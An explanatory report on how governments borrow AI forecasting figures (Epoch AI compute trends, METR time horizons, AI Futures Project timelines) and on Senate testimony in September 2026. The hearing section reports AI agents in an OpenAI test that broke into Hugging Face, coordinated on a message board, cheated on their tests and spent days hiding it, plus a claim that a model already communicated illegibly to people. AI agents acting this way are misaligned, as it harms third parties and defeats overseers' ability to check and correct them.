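# How governments and international bodies use the work of AI forecasting organizations

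## Forecasting groups and the measurements officials borrow

AI forecasting means measuring how quickly artificial intelligence is improving and estimating what future systems will be able to do. Governments want such estimates when they write rules for AI developers, plan power supply for data centres or assess security risks, but few collect the underlying data, so officials borrow it from a handful of small specialist organizations. The figures appear in laws, national strategies, ministers' speeches, testimony to legislatures and the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that an international panel of experts writes for governments.

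These forecasting groups do different kinds of work. Some measure what has already happened, such as how much computing power went into a model. Others extend past trends, ask people for probabilities, or write detailed scenarios for the next few years. When a number appears in a government document, readers can easily miss which kind of work produced it.

### The four main groups

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that began in 2021. It keeps free public databases on AI models, chips, data centres and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the models database covered more than 3,700 systems in November 2026, the oldest from 1950. Most of this work is measurement, or estimation where companies don't publish the figures. Some of it is extrapolation, which assumes that a past trend will continue. For example, Epoch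 AI has projected how many future models will pass given levels of computing power.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It started as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Its best-known product is the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced it. The time horizon is a measurement, though METR also draws a trend line through the results. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

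The Forecasting Research Institute, founded in 2022, asks subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting world events, how likely they think future events are. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast threats to humanity, argued with each other and revised their answers. The results are called elicited forecasts. They are a record of what informed people believe, and nobody can score them until the date in the question arrives.

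The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes one possible course of events in order, with numbers that could be checked later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities in the scenario had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The group also publishes dated forecasts based on a mathematical model and its members' judgement.

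### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, so researchers and lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for capability. Developers often do not disclose it, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its models database, describes two main ways to estimate it from other information.

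One way is to count the operations. A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

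training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), describes a model with 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer and got about 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from some 62 million parameters in the model's embedding tables, where the program looks values up and does almost no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, the parameter count should include only the parameters in use.

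The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by Nvidia V100 chips. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Epoch AI assumed, so at 30% utilization the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI specified neither the number format nor the utilization, and at 50% utilization the total would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

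Epoch AI prefers the operation count when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. When developers disclose very little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It warns researchers against using those estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores.

Epoch AI labels each entry to show how far off its estimate may be, and attaches a 90% range to each label. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A missing utilization figure, as with ImageGPT, would not by itself move an estimate out of the Confident class. GPT-4 is in the Speculative class because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. The widest ranges therefore tend to apply to models from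 secretive developers, including some of the companies regulators care about most.

### Computing a time horizon

A time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whatever it cost to train. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not describe how long the AI works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

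METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to go by, takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

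METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks while being timed. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Timing people is expensive, and the original study used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the newer set have no usable human time and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Human times are most often missing for the longest tasks, and METR (2026) had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

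Next, the AI attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Kwa and colleagues write it as

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

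where *t* is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies the other two values for each model. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half.

The same equation shows why the 80% horizon is so much shorter. Rearranged, it puts the odds of success at (*h*/*t*)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If β is about 1, the odds reach 4 only when the task is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, which is almost exactly that ratio. The rest of its curve, with β at 1, would look like this:

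| Success rate | Odds of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 6.6 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 36 seconds |

The last two rows are calculated from the formula. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. The ratio between horizons also varies from model to model. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons overall. The gap was a little wider for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If an official quotes a horizon without its success rate, readers cannot tell which horizon is meant, and the possible values can differ by a factor of four or more.

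Horizon estimates for individual models are rather imprecise. Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI, and few of the tasks are long enough to measure the newest models well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks were becoming harder to measure.

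The trend across models is more reliable than any single model's horizon. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so it affects the slope less than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by adding the uncertainty in human completion times that METR's method ignores. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

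A harder problem is interpreting increases in time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The scale is also not general, because METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and related research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR reports similar exponential growth in those fields but very different absolute horizons.

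### From a growth rate to a date

METR usually states growth as a doubling time, while Epoch AI often states it as a multiple per year. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly multiple of 2 to the power 12/*d*.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 8× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× |
| 4 months | 8× | 64× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 102× |

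Doubling times of seven and eight months describe similar growth, but a trend that doubles every four months will, after two years, be almost six times as high as one that started at the same level and doubles every seven. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 212 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, which is equivalent to growth of 2.8× to 4.4× a year. METR's later estimates for recent years are faster, and governments have quoted several of them. Annual growth rates can also be converted into doubling times. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, so they double every 6 months and about every 7.6 months, respectively.

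Anyone with a starting horizon and a doubling time can project when AI will handle tasks of a given length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A month of human work is about 167 hours, some 170 times longer, which takes 7.4 doublings to reach. AI would get to that length in mid-2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in August 2027 if it doubles every four. Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation put the date between late 2028 and early 2031. They measured the 59 minutes, but the projected dates also assume that growth continues at a steady rate, which timing the tasks more carefully cannot confirm.

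The AI Futures Project's forecasts combine measurements with the forecasters' own judgment. Its model originally used METR's horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does, so the forecasters have to choose a value. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That change, together with newer METR data, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

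By November 2026 the main evidence had changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The forecast may well be right, but officials cannot check the part of its reasoning that depends on the redacted evidence.

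### Background, planning input and legal trigger

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how an official uses the figure. Often it is only background, and no decision depends on its exact value. The International AI Safety Report uses METR's chart this way. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve, and that it hardly matters whether the latest model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That seems right for background use, because METR knows the slope much better than the level.

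A figure becomes an input to a plan when someone uses it to calculate what will be needed. Suppose a ministry is deciding how much computing capacity to build. If it assumes that demand will grow 3× a year, it will expect 27 times today's demand after three years, compared with 64 times at 4× a year. The growth rate has to be accurate and has to hold until construction is finished.

A law can use a measurement to set the point at which a duty or presumption begins. The EU's AI Act does this with training compute, setting a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks". Growth rates can't be used to decide whether a particular model has crossed such a threshold. Time horizons would suit the purpose badly, since METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised its tasks and testing software, with no change in the model. Training compute is more suitable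 because a training run uses a definite number of operations, which the developer can count from its records. Outsiders have to estimate that number, which is harder. An estimate that Epoch AI classes as Confident must exceed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before its whole 90% range lies above the EU's threshold, and one classed as Speculative must exceed 3 × 10²⁶.

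## How trend figures travel from research groups to officials

Officials can take a growth rate directly from a research group's website, but they often first see it elsewhere. Commonly, a group publishes an open dataset or chart, data portals and annual reports republish it, think tanks interpret it, and parliamentary research services brief legislators on it. Eventually a civil servant or minister puts the number in a strategy or speech. Some figures skip most of these steps, and others are passed on in conversation. Most of these intermediaries add something useful and leave something else out.

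In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier AI models was growing 4–5x a year. Liz Kendall, the UK's Technology Secretary, used the same figure in a 2026 essay.

### The original estimate

The estimate comes from Sevilla (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. Jaime Sevilla is Epoch AI's director. The database then held 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, and Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to several overlapping groups of them. "4–5x" summarizes these results:

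| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models (top ten by compute at release) | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Largest language models, recent | from about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

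Epoch AI called its conclusion tentative. It found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed around 2018, but the rate after the slowdown depends on which models are included. The 4.2× figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used an unusual amount of compute for their time. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3×.

Epoch AI then recommended summarizing all of this as growth of 4–5x a year, so the researchers made the first big simplification themselves. It was reasonable, because that range fits the later data. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year predicts a largest model of about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x predicts 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates it at 2 × 10²⁵.

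The number has also changed since then. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI now gives roughly 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. All of these figures are legitimate, so anyone quoting one needs to include its date and the group of models it covers.

### Data portals and annual reports

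Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, republishes the individual data points behind the trend. Its *Notable AI models* page shows whether a developer reported a model's training compute or Epoch AI estimated it. The page also includes Epoch AI's error grades, Our World in Data's processing notes and a link to an archived copy, so very little information is lost at this step. The dates could confuse readers, though, because the page lists 26 November 2026 as the retrieval date and 12 March 2025 as the date of the last update.

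The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reaches policymakers more directly. In April 2026 its lead presented the findings in Washington at the Brookings Institution's *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026) event. For Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the team took a snapshot of Epoch AI's database on 12 February 2026, sorted the models by country and sector, and counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. They warn that the database is a hand-picked selection rather than a census, and that yearly totals may differ from the previous edition because Epoch AI keeps adding older models.

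Most of these warnings are in footnotes and chapter text, and busy readers may see only the overview. In the overview, Stanford HAI writes that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. According to the chapter's highlights, this figure is the growth of the world's total stock of AI chips. Someone who read only the overview could easily conclude that growth in training compute had slowed from 4–5x a year to 3.3x.

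Converting an annual growth rate into a doubling time can also change a figure. In its policy highlights from the previous year's AI Index, Stanford HAI (2025) told policymakers that training compute for notable models doubles "approximately every five months". Epoch AI's page from September 2025 gives "roughly every six months" beside the figure of 4.4x a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.6 months. Taken literally, a five-month doubling time means growth of about 4,100 times over five years, while a six-month one means about 1,000 times.

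### Think tanks

Think tanks supply an argument about what the trend means for policy. One careful example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, repeats the 4–5x figure with its dates, 2010 to May 2024, and gives the source in a footnote. It leaves out the intervals and the slowdown, but it discusses whether growth can continue, given the cost of training, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of running so many together. It cites a 2022 analysis which suggested that the trend could last another 8 to 18 years. The rest of the article is about how courts and regulators could use compute as a measure of risk, a question Epoch AI had not tried to answer.

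By contrast, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used a similar figure to draw a conclusion about US infrastructure. It wrote that the compute needed for the most powerful models grows by "around a factor of 5 each year" and shows little sign of slowing, so staying at the forefront would probably require the United States to be able to build five-gigawatt clusters within five years. Choosing 5x instead of 4x matters a lot over that period, because 5x annual growth multiplies compute by 3,125 and 4x multiplies it by 1,024.

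*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written for policymakers, similarly converts the trend in time horizons into dates. It says that if growth continues, AI could do a week of human work in 2028, a month's worth in 2029 and a year's worth in 2031. It keeps the main caveats, that the estimates are noisy and the tasks cover only software, but it gives a single year for each milestone. Kwa and colleagues projected a range of more than two years for month-long tasks. A single year is easier to remember and plan around, but it makes the projection look more precise than it is.

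Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) includes responses from several think-tank researchers who say they rely heavily on its work. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says Epoch AI is among the organizations he cites most. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center says a report on Germany's compute strategy relied on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters and informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Epoch AI selected these responses, so they are evidence that its data sometimes reaches officials through think tanks, but not of how often this happens.

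### Parliamentary research services

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes briefings for members of the US Congress and their staff. The briefings have room to explain a subject and connect it to pending bills, and CRS revises them. They credit sources unevenly. *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, updated in November 2026, attributes the idea that models improve with more compute to "some AI researchers" and names none of the forecasting groups. The same briefing credits its map of data centres to a named dataset and warns that the data are illustrative.

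Revising a report can make the source of a figure more visible. The January version of the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) identified the source of its opening estimate of US data-centre electricity use only in a numbered note. The May version gave the same number but began the sentence by crediting Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so a staff member who copied that sentence into a memo would have copied the source too.

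The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mainly supports Parliament's select committees. According to its *Editorial policy*, POST publishes peer-reviewed briefings and helps Parliament find experts. Peer review should catch some errors, but it can't keep a briefing current, and POST's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explainer warns that POST does not necessarily update its briefings. Briefings on AI go out of date quickly. The largest training run that Epoch AI now knows of, for Grok 4, used about 25 times as much compute as its estimate for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

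### The figure in a minister's essay

Kendall wrote in *24 Months*, an essay on the Substack newsletter UK Sovereign AI, that frontier training compute "has grown four to five times every year for over a decade", and with "remarkable consistency". The growth rate and time span match Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which is very probably their origin, but Kendall does not name Epoch AI. The essay appeared after her speech of 28 April, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), which it mentions.

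| | Rate | Source | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla (2024) | 4–5x a year | Epoch AI's own database | 2010 to May 2024 | "Tentatively", with an interval for each trend |
| *The Role of Compute Thresholds* | 4–5x a year | In a footnote | 2010 to May 2024 | No interval, but discusses limits to future growth |
| *24 Months* | "four to five times every year" | Not named | "over a decade" | None |

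The rate itself reached officials unchanged, and Epoch AI's current estimate suggests that it was still about right in 2026. The phrases "every year" and "remarkable consistency" are harder to defend, because Epoch AI had fitted an average over many years and had found that growth at the frontier slowed. For the short period from February 2022 to May 2024, its estimate for notable models was 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Over 24 months, compute would grow by a factor of about 2 at the low end of that interval and about 140 at the high end.

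I doubt this did much harm, given what Kendall used the figure for.

 The essay makes a general case for urgency, and none of its proposals depends on whether compute grew steadily.

A document with full references can still mislead. In a 2025 evidence annex on UK computing needs, Kendall's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), cites Epoch AI for the number of large models, the growth of training datasets and the performance of chips, often with the month of access. For the growth of training compute, however, it uses an OpenAI analysis of 2012 to 2018, taken from a 2019 magazine article, and writes that compute "has been rising seven times faster than Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The OpenAI analysis found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew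 about 11.5x a year, which is more than twice Epoch AI's rate. Its data also end at about the time that frontier growth slowed, according to Epoch AI. The annex gives the dates in a footnote, but its main text presents the old trend as current.

### Routes that run through people

Researchers also talk to officials directly. In 2025, Epoch AI's staff briefed congressional staff, the UK government's AI directorate, and members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference. They also took part in the first meeting of DSIT's AI Energy Council. Some forecasting researchers testify to legislatures or help write the International AI Safety Report. In a conversation, officials can ask how wide the uncertainty interval is or whether the trend has changed, which they can't do when reading a chart in a report.

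Governments also pay for advice. Epoch AI lists consultations for DSIT in 2024/25 and for the EU AI Office in 2026. It says it makes no policy recommendations, though it may point out a policy's consequences, for example by estimating how many developers a compute threshold would cover. It prefers work it can publish, but makes exceptions when governments need advice on sensitive topics. It may also leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off its list, so outsiders can't trace everything officials learn this way.

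In a secondment, a specialist works inside a government team while remaining employed elsewhere. For the same 2025 annex, an employee of the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics joined DSIT's team on secondment to help model the environmental effects of AI, while DSIT kept responsibility for the results. Fellowships work in a similar way, and the staff list in a committee report on AI governance (House of Commons, 2024) includes a POST fellow. Other specialists take government jobs. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

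People who leave research groups to work for governments or international bodies know which caveats matter and whom to ask about a new figure. They may also bring their former colleagues' assumptions, which readers of the finished document couldn't check because it wouldn't cite a source for them.

### Many citations, one source

Intermediaries are useful mostly because officials and research groups have limited time and expertise. Few ministers will read an appendix comparing exponential fits, and Epoch AI could not write a legal analysis of compute thresholds for every government. Intermediaries can also improve on the original, as Our World in Data does when it separates reported figures from estimated ones. When intermediaries keep the references, officials can find the original data quickly. For example, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited an Epoch AI article by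 author, title and date in written testimony to a House committee (Mahmood, 2026).

The main danger is that officials mistake one estimate for several. An official might see similar compute trends in the AI Index, a think-tank report and a government annex, and count them as three independent confirmations even if all three used Epoch AI's database.

It can be hard to see when sources rely on the same data. Nine of the 118 notes in DSIT's annex link directly to Epoch AI, and eight more list it among several sources, mostly for analysis by the consultancy McKinsey. DSIT used McKinsey's projections of computing demand in its environmental model, which put ten-year emissions from UK AI computing at 34 to 123 million tonnes of CO₂. The emissions estimate therefore also relies partly on Epoch AI's work, though the annex does not show how much difference that work made. Forecasts can overlap in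 the same way. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch AI that he had used its capabilities index to set the rate of software progress in a forecasting model, so any agreement between that model and Epoch AI's trends comes partly from the shared data.

If Epoch AI had underestimated every model's compute by half, the growth rate would be unaffected, but errors that get worse over time would distort it. Such errors are a real possibility because the leading developers disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Any bias in the estimates for those models would pass into every document that uses the database. A second analysis of the same data would reveal mistakes in the curve-fitting, but only separate measurements or disclosure by the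 developers would reveal bias in the estimates themselves.

The same overlap makes influence hard to measure. Epoch AI reports 107 "notable mentions in media & reports" for 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, but it does not separate policy documents from news articles or explain what makes a mention notable. A count of policy documents that name Epoch AI would be more informative, though it would still leave out Kendall's essay. Whoever did the count would also have to decide whether DSIT's annex is one citation, nine or seventeen.

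## Testimony to legislatures and replies to public consultations

Forecasting groups also give their figures directly to governments by testifying to legislatures and answering public consultations. Both leave a public record of who told officials what, and when, but it is much harder to find out how officials used the information.

### How testimony works

In the US Congress, the chair of a committee or subcommittee chooses the subject of a hearing and invites most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses some of the others. A witness normally sends a written statement in advance, summarizes it aloud in about five minutes and answers questions. Members can send more questions in writing afterwards. These parts have separate headings in the published record, as in that of an emergency-management hearing held by the House Subcommittee on Economic Development, Public Buildings,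 and Emergency Management (2025).

A written statement has room for definitions, sources and ranges that mostly don't fit in a five-minute talk, but the talk gives members a chance to ask what a number means. Readers also need to check whom a witness speaks for. When a researcher from RAND, a policy research organization, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on advanced AI in March 2025, the written statement included a note that the opinions were the author's, not RAND's.

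Some briefings leave no public record. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced an hour-long session for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with METR's Ajeya Cotra among the three speakers. METR's president testified publicly two weeks later.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry with a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. A hearing followed three weeks later. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists five witnesses: Chris Painter of METR; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project;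 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos. Hawley also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate mostly covered what METR had found when it investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents. In the written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told senators that policymakers needed factual information about "what we have actually observed" from AI systems. According to Liu's account of the hearing, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 12% of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 7% took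 part in the breach. Painter also said that the agents had cheated on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces a five-minute talk. Kokotajlo's central claim was that AI companies are trying to automate AI research itself, and that people will struggle to supervise what follows. Kokotajlo said the team thought this could happen "any year now" and gave a personal guess of about 50% by the end of 2028, but did not give a range of dates or explain the 50% figure. The talk also left out time horizons and compute trends, the figures that officials borrow most often from forecasting groups.

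| Claim | Witness | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents joined the message board and 700 took part in the breach | Painter | Counts from METR's investigation |
| The breach was an offshoot of a more ambitious goal the agents had | Painter | Interpretation of the agents' behaviour |
| Companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years | Hobbhahn | Judgement |
| There is about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo | Personal forecast |
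| OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their compute for AI research and development | Kokotajlo | "Recent estimates", with no source given in the talk |
| Automated research would involve swarms of agents hundreds of times larger | Kokotajlo | Projection |

The counts are the firmest evidence here, but they describe a single incident, so senators can't use them to judge how often agents behave this way. Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on its premises. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

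Painter's advice followed from that problem. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Painter called for companies to disclose more about what their most advanced models can do and about incidents involving them. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Kokotajlo also wanted more transparency and thought companies should have to disclose incident logs, how much compute they devote to alignment and control research, and data that would help outsiders measure and predict AI progress. Forecasters would use some of this information themselves, so better disclosure would probably improve their next forecasts.

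Kokotajlo's other proposal was to move compute away from AI research and development, for example by cutting its share fivefold, from about 50% to 10%. Kokotajlo said this would slow the race significantly, but did not say by how much. Epoch AI says that spending on compute grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If total compute grew at the same rates, research would have as much compute as before the cut after about 14 months at Anthropic and 18 months at OpenAI. The delay to automated research could be longer or shorter, since progress also depends on ideas and staff.

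### What the senators did with it

The senators spent much of the hearing on legal liability. Hawley argued that a company should pay for serious harm caused by its product, and wanted a law making AI developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced this bill on 29 September, the day before the hearing. The testimony therefore can't have prompted it, though METR's earlier findings about the incident may have contributed. Of the witnesses, Ohm gave the advice closest to Hawley's bill, recommending strict liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove fault.

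Other senators used the hearing to support positions they probably already held. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, promoted an existing bill, written by Hawley, for a federal programme to test advanced AI. Kim argued that voluntary commitments from companies weren't enough. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments.

Some of the discussion engaged seriously with the forecasters' subject. Liu reports that the prospect of AI systems building their successors led to a debate about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let autonomous agents operate uncontrolled. Gallego also asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people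 can't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, explaining that researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before.

Most of these arguments depend little on whether automated research arrives in 2027 or 2029. Liability rules and incident reporting would be useful either way. The date matters much more for Kokotajlo's proposal on compute, because a restriction that begins after companies have automated their research would be too late to slow the race to automate it.

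### A forecast six weeks later

On 10 November, 41 days after the hearing, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

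Kokotajlo's milestone in the Senate, AI doing "the whole research process, not just the coding", was looser, and he gave no test for when a company has reached it. A company could pass the Superhuman AI Researcher test and still keep people for a few jobs they do better than AI, so full automation might come somewhat later. The November forecast also has an explicit condition about slowdowns, which the oral statement lacked.

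Still, the two milestones are close enough for a rough comparison. In August, Kokotajlo had published a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, the same probability and deadline he gave the senators. If he meant approximately the same thing in both places, his median date moved forward by about a year or more between the hearing and the November post.

The group's Automated Coder forecasts do not belong in this comparison because that milestone concerns only software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it had already reached mid-2028 by his and his colleagues' April update. Someone who compared that date with the Senate figure might wrongly think the forecast had barely changed since spring.

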